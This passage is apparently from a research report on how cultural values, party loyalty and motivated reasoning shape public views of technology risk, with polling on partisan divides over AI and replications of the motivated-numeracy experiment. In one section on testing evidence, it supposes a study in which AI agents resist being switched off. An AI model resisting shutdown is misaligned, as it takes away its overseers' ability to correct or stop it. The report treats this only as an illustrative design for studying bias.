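When an egalitarian expert argued for suspension and a hierarchical expert for continuing, egalitarian and hierarchical readers were further apart than in the simpler version. When the experts swapped positions, egalitarian readers became more favorable to nanotechnology than hierarchical readers. When readers were equally likely to find either kind of expert on either side, they still disagreed, but their values no longer reliably predicted which side they took. On the other scale, swapping the experts' positions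 narrowed the gap between individualists and communitarians but did not clearly reverse it.

Braman and colleagues conclude that an expert's apparent values influenced people more than the content of the arguments did. They suggest two reasons. Readers may trust an expert who resembles them to know the subject, or they may take the expert's opinion as a sign of what people like them think and move towards it to affirm that they belong. Only the second is identity-protective cognition, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The results do suggest that egalitarians had no fixed objection to nanotechnology, since they changed sides so easily.

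The uses people associate with a technology also affect how they judge its risks and benefits. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises a third experiment, which varied the use of nanotechnology that a text emphasised. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists see greater benefits, and egalitarians and communitarians see greater risks. Emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Texts about using nanotechnology against frightening dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater, made people more worried about nanotechnology itself.

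### Technologies that did not divide Americans

Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised" to follow nuclear power and genetically modified organisms into political conflict. In the United States, nanotechnology did not become a source of political conflict, and genetically modified food turned out to be a poor example of one. Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* compares the politics of 1,800 Americans with their answers to a 2014 survey about nine risks. A correlation of 0 would mean that people's politics did not help predict their answers, and −1 would mean that more conservative people always saw less risk.

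| Risk | Correlation with conservative politics |
|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.65 |
| Private gun possession | −0.55 |
| Fracking (fracturing rock to extract oil and gas) | −0.50 |
| Nanotechnology, genetically modified food, food colorings, artificial sweeteners, mobile phones, power lines | between −0.11 and 0.04 |

According to Kahan, environmental campaigners tried for more than ten years to make Americans afraid of nanotechnology, but three-quarters of the public still knew little or nothing about it, even though companies had put it into some 2,000 consumer products. Campaigners for labels on genetically modified food spent $25 million on referendums in Oregon, Washington and California, all left-leaning states, and lost all three. Fewer than half of Americans knew that shops already sold such food. Pacific Standard's *The Less People Understand Science, the More Afraid of GMOs They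 Are* likewise describes opinions about food science as changeable and only weakly tied to party. In Europe, by contrast, similar campaigns made many people anxious about genetically modified food, and regulators kept it off the market.

Genetically modified food fits the theory of cultural cognition poorly. Companies profit from it and activists want governments to restrict it, so the theory implies that individualists would defend it and egalitarians would fear it. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* similarly argues that if conservatives doubted climate science only because they feared regulation, they should welcome genetically modified food as a business opportunity. In the 2014 survey, people's politics made almost no difference to their opinion of genetically modified food.

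In his later work, Kahan argues that people usually learn what is safe by watching others they trust. Seeing a friend eat genetically modified corn chips without worrying is more reassuring than any expert report. This works badly once people associate a position with a group's identity, because they then judge who counts as an expert by whether that person agrees with their side. If that is right, people's values divide them over a technology only when something links the technology to those values, and the theory does not predict which technologies this will happen to.

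Kahan also warns against studying only the technologies that people fight about. A researcher who looks only at climate change may blame misinformation or public ignorance of science, and miss that both are also common where there is no political dispute. Someone who explains the AI dispute by the lobbying around it may make the same mistake. The 2014 survey measured people's ordinary politics instead of the two cultural scales, so it does not exactly repeat the 2006 experiment. But its results make it hard to treat a division in the laboratory as a forecast of how the public will react.

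### Which topics divide the better educated

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested whether education brings the sides together on six topics. They used answers from the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. They first checked whether political conservatism or religious fundamentalism predicted people's answers, and then whether the gap was wider among people with more schooling, more science courses or better scores on a science quiz.

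| Topic | Politics predicted answers | Religion predicted answers | Gap wider among the better educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | No | Yes, by politics |
| Nanotechnology | No | Yes | No |
| Genetically modified food | No | No | No |

Among more educated people, gaps in opinion were wider mainly where groups had publicly taken sides. Education did not divide people over genetically modified food, so it does not simply make them quarrelsome. Religion predicted opinion on nanotechnology, but Drummond and Fischhoff point out that religious groups had not publicised their views on it enough for most people to know them.

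They offer three explanations. Educated people may be better at defending what they want to believe (motivated reasoning). Their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge. Or they may know better which position their side has taken, and so what to think or say. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but Kahan has tested the first more directly in an experiment on people who are good with numbers.

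The survey has other weaknesses. The main analysis of climate change used answers from only 141 people. The item on stem cells asked in a single question whether the research was worthwhile and whether the government should pay for it. The items on evolution and the Big Bang did not let people distinguish scientists' beliefs from their own. Opinions may also have shifted since 2010. Even with these weaknesses, the survey clearly shows that education did not remove the divisions.

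### Objections to the theory and its scales

The nanotechnology result comes from a small sample. About 350 people read the two paragraphs, an average of fewer than 90 in each of the four cultural groups. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to detect a difference in the predicted direction because they ignore the other direction. Even then, the division between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%, and it was not statistically significant when the team tried unsigned arguments in 2007. The evidence for a division between individualists and communitarians is stronger, because that division appeared both times. The exact size of both divisions is uncertain.

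A second difficulty is that the scales may partly measure the attitudes they are supposed to predict. Dake's egalitarianism scale included items on whether technological growth was getting in the way of sharing and brotherhood, and whether the misuse of scientific knowledge was a serious problem. Anyone who agrees with these has already partly agreed that technology is dangerous. Kahan's scales drop these items, but one of the remaining statements is that government regulation is almost always a waste of time and money. Someone might agree because they think past warnings about industry were exaggerated, in which case their beliefs about risk have shaped their values. The nanotechnology experiments are partial evidence against this objection. If overlap were the whole explanation, the scales should have predicted opinion on nanotechnology among people who read only the description, but they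 predicted it only among people who had read more.

The scales were also made for Americans. Douglas said they had an "American feel", especially in their picture of hierarchy, which draws on the country's racial history. Critics had found that Dake's scales worked badly in translation, and Kahan suspects his own would do no better. He replies that a Swede or a Brazilian would not read a complaint about "welfare cheats" as an American does, so researchers need to write new items for each country. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always blame a failure abroad on the items.

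Some cultural theorists, including Steve Rayner and Michael Thompson, have argued that these outlooks belong to institutions rather than individuals. On their view, people hold an outlook only while they occupy a role, so the same person may argue differently at work and at home. Kahan doubts this, but he knew of no experiment that had randomly moved people between institutions to test it. An AI researcher who grew more worried after leaving a company for a charity would fit Rayner's view, although she might have left because she was already worried.

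### What sorting can and cannot show

If opinion on AI follows party or cultural values, as it has begun to do in the United States, group loyalty is one possible explanation. Others remain possible because groups differ in more than loyalty.

Differences in what groups have heard cannot explain every gap between them. *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* describes party gaps over matters of fact that often persist after people receive correct information. For example, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think, wrongly, that the American government spends more on defence than on health care. Distrust of whoever made the correction could still explain why such a gap persists.

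Groups also differ in what they stand to lose. White American men worry less about environmental risks than women and minorities do. Kahan's team surveyed 1,800 people and found that the gap between the sexes came from white men with hierarchical values, who were extremely unconcerned, and that the gap between races disappeared once the team accounted for values. Kahan attributes this to the status such men gain from running industry and government. But people who run an industry may also have profits and jobs to protect. The team controlled for income and education, but this does not fully separate a man's standing in his group from his stake in the business.

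Some beliefs cluster for good reason, so clusters also need careful interpretation. Fears that AI will take jobs, help people build weapons and escape human control all depend partly on how capable it becomes, so someone can reasonably hold or dismiss all three depending on whether they expect rapid progress. A correlation between opinions on AI and opinions on gun control would be more suspicious, since the two issues have so few facts in common.

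A national survey can also miss a small group. Two programmers may vote for the same party and give identical answers on both cultural scales, yet belong to rival circles of friends, one that expects catastrophe and one that dismisses the idea. The effective altruists LeCun complains about are too few to show up clearly in a sample of 1,800 Americans. To test his complaint, researchers would have to survey people who work on AI and ask whom they know and trust as well as how they vote.

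## How party and moral loyalties came to divide opinion on AI

Nanotechnology never divided Americans by party, but artificial intelligence has begun to. In June 2025 Democrats and Republicans were equally worried about AI in daily life. By September 2026 they gave very different answers about how serious its risks are and whether it is developing too fast. These results cannot reliably be combined into one upward trend, because pollsters word their questions differently and do not all count party supporters in the same way. A change is only safe to measure between answers to the same question.

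### Pew's question about concern and excitement

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

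At first, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023 (Tech Brew, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, 2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell nine points after 2023, to 50%. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

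Up to 2023, both parties grew more worried by roughly the same amount, as people with different prior beliefs would if they were reacting to the same news. That news was most likely the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. After 2023 the parties moved in opposite directions, which looks more like party loyalty, although the movements were small for two years.

Pew asked the question again in June 2026, and 52% of adults were more concerned than excited. Its article breaks the results down by age but not by party, so the latest party figures in this series are still those from 2025, when the parties were level.

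### Where the parties stood in 2026

Other questions now show wide gaps between the parties. In a poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A week later, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

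More than half of Republicans were therefore on the worried side of the AP-NORC question. About eight in ten adults, with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, which they had argued about long before AI. When a poll reports only the people who chose "very serious", a difference in how strongly people feel can look like a disagreement about whether there is a danger.

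Pollsters have asked some questions more than once, so we can compare the answers over time. The first three questions in the table are Pew's. The confidence figures come from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*. The last row is from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares conservatives with liberals rather than comparing the two parties.

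| Share of people who are… | Republicans, before | Democrats, before | Republicans, after | Democrats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (2023 and 2025) | 59% | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| Not confident that the US government will regulate AI effectively (2024 and 2026) | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly (2024 and 2026) | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |
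| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (2023 and 2026; conservatives and liberals) | 45% | 42% | 44% | 61% |

In every row, Democrats or liberals became more worried relative to the other side, by 13 to 29 points. Four separate questions that all moved the same way are better evidence of a growing political divide than any trend inferred by comparing different polls.

The largest shift, on confidence in the government, probably has the least to do with AI. Joe Biden was president at the time of the 2024 survey and Donald Trump at the time of the 2026 one, and people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In the same survey, a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. These answers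 reflect opinions of the regulator at least as much as opinions of AI.

The row on human extinction is harder to explain away because it does not mention a government. If YouGov used the same wording in both years, almost all the change came from liberals, and conservatives were about as worried as in 2023.

### What party leaders said, and when

If people take their opinions from their parties, their views should shift after their leaders' views do. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Trump has said the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared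 with 34% of Democrats.

Republican leaders have been less united on AI than those speeches suggest. Tech Brew describes a split between the party's AI enthusiasts and its populists, and notes that 99 senators voted down a proposal to stop states from making their own AI rules. A loyal Republican could find a prominent Republican to agree with on either side.

Democrats had an even weaker signal to follow. Biden stressed the need to keep advanced AI away from adversaries such as China, which gave Democrats little reason to fear the technology itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republican Party and 39% trusted neither, so the public does not see either party as clearly better on the issue. Democrats may have been reacting against Trump's enthusiasm for AI rather than following their own leaders. Only 31% of adults approved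 of his handling of AI.

The dates also fit this explanation only partly. Concern among Democrats, as measured by Pew, rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by 2023, when a Democrat was president and Vance had not yet spoken in Paris. The decline among Republicans fits better, but it happened over two years, and most of that period was before Trump returned to office.

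### Other reasons the parties could have moved apart

The danger from AI depends partly on how well the government oversees it. A Democrat who expected Biden's officials to restrain the companies, and expects Trump's officials to encourage them, has reason to raise her estimate of the risk even if she has learned nothing new about the technology. A Republican who thinks Trump's officials are more competent has reason to lower his. Pollsters could test for this by describing one set of rules to everyone and asking how dangerous AI would be under them. If the gap between the parties shrank, much of it must have come from different expectations about policy, although party loyalty could still have shaped those expectations.

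A simpler possible explanation is disappointment with the government. The Next Web (2026) attributes the public's distrust to Washington's failure to produce a coherent set of AI rules after months of deliberation and a scrapped executive order. This may help explain why confidence fell in the population as a whole, but it does not explain why confidence rose among Republicans, who were watching the same government.

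Age could also contribute to the party divide. In a poll described by The Washington Times (2026), 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Young people are especially worried about entry-level jobs, and young voters lean Democratic. On Pew's question, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while other age groups changed much less.

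This effect seems small, however. If people under 30 make up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, and concern rises by 16 points among them but not among older people, it rises by 4 points among Democrats overall and by 2.4 points among Republicans. The gap between the parties then changes by only 1.6 points, and the shifts in the table are at least eight times as large.

People also change parties. If some Democrats who were relaxed about AI became Republicans for unrelated reasons, the two parties' averages would move apart without anybody changing their mind about AI. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check this by following the same people from year to year.

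Party loyalty is compatible with all of these explanations, and several may be true together. But most of them would lead us to expect a gap between parties to open after a change of president, so the gap alone cannot show that anyone has reasoned badly.

### How AI became a party matter in state legislatures

Partisanship over AI may appear among politicians as well as the public, and politicians had to take positions on AI before most voters had given it much thought. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. About 2% replied, representing 129 legislators' offices in 44 states.

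Legislators from the two parties agreed on general questions about AI. Some 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no reliable difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about how to regulate it. Two-thirds of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties also disagreed much more about some uses of AI than others, as the table shows.

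| Use of AI | Democrats who thought the risks outweighed the benefits | Republicans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only about 43 of the legislators were Democrats, so the 12-point gap on automation could easily be chance. The gaps on police and weapons are too large to be chance, and those are also the topics on which American politicians had taken sides before AI came along. A legislator who distrusts the police with other powers can distrust them with AI without reasoning badly. Voters may not divide in the same way as legislators. Jacobson and colleagues mention a survey of the public in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI for controversial purposes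 such as predicting crime.

The researchers also followed bills that became law in three states between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's bill concerned software that estimates whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and some legislators objected. The Republican sponsor then focused on secrecy, complaining that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and a legislature with a large Republican majority passed the amended bill unanimously. A trade association of bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped write the bill.

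In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set the insurance industry against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition. Six academics testified in favor, and some of the Republicans who had spoken out against the insurance bill voted for this one, even though it sounds like the sort of heavy regulation that Republicans would resist.

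Jacobson and colleagues propose four triggers of partisanship: how advocates define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls under. Advocates can sometimes choose the policy area, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, for example, the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it look less like another fight about crime.

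It is hard to say how much each trigger matters. The Colorado insurance bill was about racial discrimination, faced an organised industry and had no academic witnesses, and any of the three could have produced the party-line vote. The researchers studied only bills that passed, and acknowledge that partisanship may have killed others. But the Colorado Republicans who opposed one AI bill and supported the next are good evidence that party loyalty was then tied to particular disputes about AI and not yet to AI in general.

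### Whether party cues change opinions

Experiments can show whether people follow their party or choose a party that already agrees with them, which surveys and votes cannot. Researchers describe a policy to all participants but tell only some of them, chosen at random, where the parties stand on it. They may invent these positions. If the two groups then give different answers, being told the parties' positions must have caused the difference.

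Experiments with artificial party cues have commonly found strong effects, but a real newspaper article usually explains the policy at some length, and the party's position may be vague or appear late in the text. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, took 70 real articles about political proposals and made a second version of each without the party cues. In survey experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinions about the proposals.

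This should lower confidence that a few speeches by Trump and Vance changed the opinions of millions of people. It does not rule out a larger influence over time, because people read many articles in a year and the small effects could add up. Participants may also have already known where the parties stood, so removing the party cue from an article would have taken away little information. That should be less of a problem for AI, because so many people associate it with neither party.

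Researchers could show people a real report about a proposed AI law, with or without the parties' names, then ask whether the law is a good idea and how likely AI is to cause serious harm. Skytte measured opinions about policy, and someone can support their party's bill without changing their estimate of the danger. Only a change in the answers about harm would show that a party cue had altered what people believe about the risk, and even that could come from trust in the party rather than loyalty to it.

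### Moral opposition to AI

People can also be loyal to a moral conviction, whether or not a party shares it. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her co-authors asked whether some people oppose AI because they think it is wrong in itself, regardless of its practical harms and benefits.

*The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, summarises a study that began by analysing 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to the post, headlines about AI used moral language about as often as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, or slightly more often, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. This shows how journalists wrote about AI, but their readers may have thought differently. A moral dispute can also stay nonpartisan, as the one over genetically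 modified food has in the United States.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Most participants did not object. Between 6% and 44% were opposed outright, and most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction. They said they would oppose the use even if the results were good, that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the research found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the four uses it covered.

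People who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others, and a statistical model with a single underlying score for each person fitted the answers best. The researchers conclude that opponents have a general moral feeling about AI instead of separate opinions about the risks and benefits of each use. However, a general belief could produce the same pattern. For example, someone who thinks that AI companies built all their systems on other people's work without permission would object to both AI art and AI lawyers for that reason.

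*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked 587 Americans about 100 uses of AI and found that five perceived qualities largely predicted how acceptable each use was: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. This explains why some uses attract more objections than others, while Oldemburgo de Mello and her co-authors explain why some people object more than others, so the two accounts can both be right. A person with a strong general dislike of AI may still think an AI companion is worse than an AI that sorts the post.

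In the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI would help. A person whose moralisation score had been one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average scorer and someone in the top sixth) used AI 42% less. This is good evidence that the opposition was sincere, because people who were only trying to sound virtuous would have had little reason to give up that help more than a year later. It is weaker evidence that morality was the cause, since somebody who disliked AI for practical reasons might also have scored higher and used it less.

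### Whether ignoring consequences is a bias

The summary on Marginal Revolution draws a harsher conclusion than these results support. It suggests that if a critic offers three reasons to oppose AI and each one fails, he is probably feeling rather than thinking.

Most people hold some moral views that do not depend on results. Someone who thinks it wrong to read a friend's diary would probably still think so even if the friend would never find out. Philosophers call such views deontological because they judge an act by whether it breaks a duty or violates a right. An illustrator who believes that training AI on her drawings without consent is a kind of theft can hold that view however good the resulting pictures are. Her view does not rest on evidence, so she has not misjudged any. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that such a stand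 on AI could be reasonable but questions whether it is.

Motivated reasoning begins when the moral view changes beliefs about facts. The researchers found that people who moralised AI typically defended their opposition in practical terms. Suppose the illustrator also says that AI art will destroy the market for human art. If good evidence showed that the market was growing, she could accept it and still object to the theft. If she instead searched it for faults she would have overlooked in evidence on her side, her principle would be distorting her judgement of the facts. The surveys do not distinguish these responses, because the researchers asked whether people would still be opposed, not whether they would believe the good news.

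An opponent of AI may also have innocent reasons for giving practical arguments. Her listeners may not share her principle, or she may have both practical and principled objections. Answers to hypothetical questions can also be hard to interpret, because people asked to imagine that AI has proved beneficial may find this so unlikely that they answer about the AI they know.

These findings also don't apply to everyone who worries about AI. The surveys asked about uses such as art and companionship, and a person can be comfortable with both while thinking that a much more capable system might kill people. That fear is about consequences, so someone who holds it should worry less if such systems turn out to be safe. If she would not, her critics have a better case against her than against the illustrator.

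The same test applies to enthusiasts. Some people think nobody has the right to block technological progress, even if the technology does a great deal of harm. This is also a moral conviction, and it becomes a source of bias in the same way, when they start to find every report of harm unconvincing.

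## Testing whether people judge evidence by its conclusion

Surveys can show that opinion on AI has begun to follow party lines, but not how people handle evidence. To test that, psychologists give people studies that differ only in their conclusion. Suppose researchers write a report on whether AI agents resist being switched off. Half the readers, chosen at random, get a version in which the agents resisted, and the rest get one in which they complied. Both versions describe the same method and number of trials. If readers who are worried about AI praise the method when the agents resisted and find fault with it when they complied, and sceptical readers do the opposite, something besides the method has influenced their judgement.

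### The death penalty experiment

The classic experiment of this kind appears in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 48 undergraduates. Half supported the death penalty and thought it deterred murder, and the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study supported deterrence and the other counted against it, but the researchers varied which was which, so that each method supported deterrence for half of the students.

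The students also read criticisms of each study and its authors' replies. They then rated how well each study had been done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence about three points higher than the other one. Opponents rated the study that found no deterrence about two points higher. The researchers had switched which method went with which result, so a difference in quality between the two methods cannot explain these ratings.

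After reading both studies, supporters said they were more in favor of the death penalty than at the start, and opponents said they were more against it. Psychologists use the term attitude polarisation when two sides move further apart after seeing the same evidence. This is the more famous of the two results but the less certain, because the students reported their own change of mind. Someone who has just found flaws in the other side's study may feel more convinced without having changed their opinion. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues used a similar procedure and also asked people for their opinions before and after reading. Those answers did not show the two sides moving apart.

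### How large the bias is

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), by Peter Ditto and colleagues, combined 51 experiments in which more than 18,000 participants judged matched pieces of information that either suited or challenged their politics. Participants tended to judge information more favorably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of about 0.25. That is roughly the correlation that would result if 62% of people gave a good mark to evidence that suited their side and 38% gave a good mark to evidence that did not. The bias is clear on average, but many people in such experiments give fair marks to unwelcome evidence.

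The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that many of the 51 experiments did not measure bias, because people with different earlier beliefs can reasonably rate the same study differently. They also thought other research pointed to more bias among conservatives. Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston later ran experiments on the question and found little evidence that either side was more biased. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues have re-examined those experiments.

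This evidence is about American politics, and it doesn't show that people who worry about AI and people who don't are equally biased. It does mean that neither camp can assume, without testing, that all the bias is on the other side.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Whether a study is convincing is partly a matter of opinion, so an experiment is easier to interpret if the evidence has one correct reading. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* describes an experiment of this kind, which Kahan, Dawson and colleagues ran in 2013 with 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. They did not see the last column below, which reveals the answer.

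| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Answering correctly meant comparing the share of each group that got better, which was 75% of users (223 of 298) and 84% of non-users (107 of 128), so people who used the cream did worse. The researchers chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to look only at users, about three times as many of whom got better as got worse. The other is to compare the number of people who got better in each group, which was about twice as high for users because many more people used the cream than went without it. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings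 swapped, which made a helpful cream look harmful.

The remaining participants saw these numbers in a table about cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The table supports the ban, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the others, but a quick look suggests that bans lead to crime. The other version swapped the headings, which reversed both the first impression and the correct answer.

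Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong, which is worse than chance. They had also taken a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The most numerate tenth were right 75% of the time in the skin cream versions but only 57% of the time in the gun versions. Politics made no difference in the skin cream versions, but in the gun versions people did better when the correct answer suited their politics.

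Kahan (2017) makes the surprising claim that this gap was widest among the people who were best with numbers. The paper compares partisans who would have welcomed the correct answer with partisans who would not. The gap between them, estimated with a statistical model, was 25 percentage points among people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points among those who got seven right.

Kahan suggests that people stop thinking when their first impression pleases them. A conservative who sees 223 cities with a gun ban and rising crime has no reason to look again, however good he is at arithmetic. A liberal does, but she will find the mistake only if she can work out the proportions. The model's estimates fit this explanation. A high numeracy score improved a liberal's chance of answering correctly by 32 points when the table favored the ban, and a conservative's by 21 points when it counted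 against the ban. When the correct answer was unwelcome, a high score improved the liberal's chance by only 11 points and the conservative's by 3, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. Kahan sees this pattern as identity-protective cognition.

The result warranted caution from the start. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points. The study also had few very high scorers. If the most numerate tenth were spread evenly, about 14 of them from each political side saw each gun version.

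A person of average politics and numeracy was also 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed the reverse. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views already expected gun bans to fail. If so, some of the errors came from these expectations rather than from loyalty to a side.

### Attempts to repeat the result

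"Motivated numeracy" has come to refer to two separate findings. The first is that people read a table more accurately when the answer suits their side. The second is that this bias is stronger in numerate people. Later experiments have supported the first finding much better than the second.

*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), the earliest replication attempt from outside Kahan's group, reported the basic effect but no extra bias among numerate people. When the experimenters made participants consider competing readings of the table, numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct reading that contradicted their beliefs. This fits part of Kahan's explanation, since it suggests that numerate people go wrong by stopping early rather than by rejecting a correct answer when they see it.

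Kahan objected strongly to the claim that Ballarini and Sloman had failed to replicate his result. In emails on Andrew Gelman's blog, he complained that their sample was far smaller than his, that its members varied too little in politics and numeracy, and that the design was different. Sloman conceded that they had tested the idea rather than repeated the experiment, but he stood by the report because each person had done several problems and the results looked systematic. Gelman, a statistician, sided with Kahan about the word "replicate".

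Mark Brandt, in a guest post on Kahan's website, explains why giving people more problems doesn't make up for having too few participants. More problems help researchers compare one problem with another, but they need more people to compare liberals with conservatives, or numerate people with others. Ballarini and Sloman had 66 students, and 1% of them were conservative. Kahan was right that such a sample could reveal very little about numeracy and politics.

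His defence works less well against the larger experiments that followed. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) replaced the evidence about guns with evidence that a stricter immigration policy either reduced or increased radicalisation. They found the basic effect, though it was only just statistically significant, and no sign that numeracy made it larger. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money at 746, so they could have missed a small influence of numeracy. Unlike Kahan, they also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic beforehand.

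Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, committed to a plan before collecting data. Scholars disagree about how to classify the outcome. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), some of whom had worked on the replication, say in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* that this well-powered study did not reproduce Kahan's finding about numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count its results as mixed.

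In Strömbäck and colleagues' own experiment, Swedes who thought of themselves mainly as Swedes were 14 percentage points less likely than self-described world citizens to read correctly a table in which crime fell after refugees arrived. Swedes who valued equality at work over free choice were 13 percentage points less likely than others to read correctly a table in which companies with gender quotas made less money. More numerate people were less biased about refugees but more biased about quotas. Giving some participants only 45 seconds to answer made no difference to the bias.

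Stagnaro and colleagues answered Kahan's complaint about samples most directly. They recruited from a panel that represents the American population, which one of the original researchers had agreed beforehand was suitable. They used the original numbers but divided people among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the bias was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although the difference could have been chance.

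| Experiment | Participants | Topic | Did people do better when the answer suited them? | Were numerate people more biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 66 students | Several | Yes | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | About 1,200 Swedes | Refugees | Yes | No, less biased |
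| Strömbäck and colleagues | The same people | Gender quotas | Yes | Yes |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five topics | Yes | No |

Some replications support Kahan's side as well. He and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and reported the same result. So did an independent team that asked 504 Australians about climate change. Reviews differ in how many successes and failures they count, probably in part because the name "motivated numeracy" has two meanings. Connor and colleagues, for example, said they had reproduced the "motivated numeracy effect" but also reported that numerate people were no more polarised than others.

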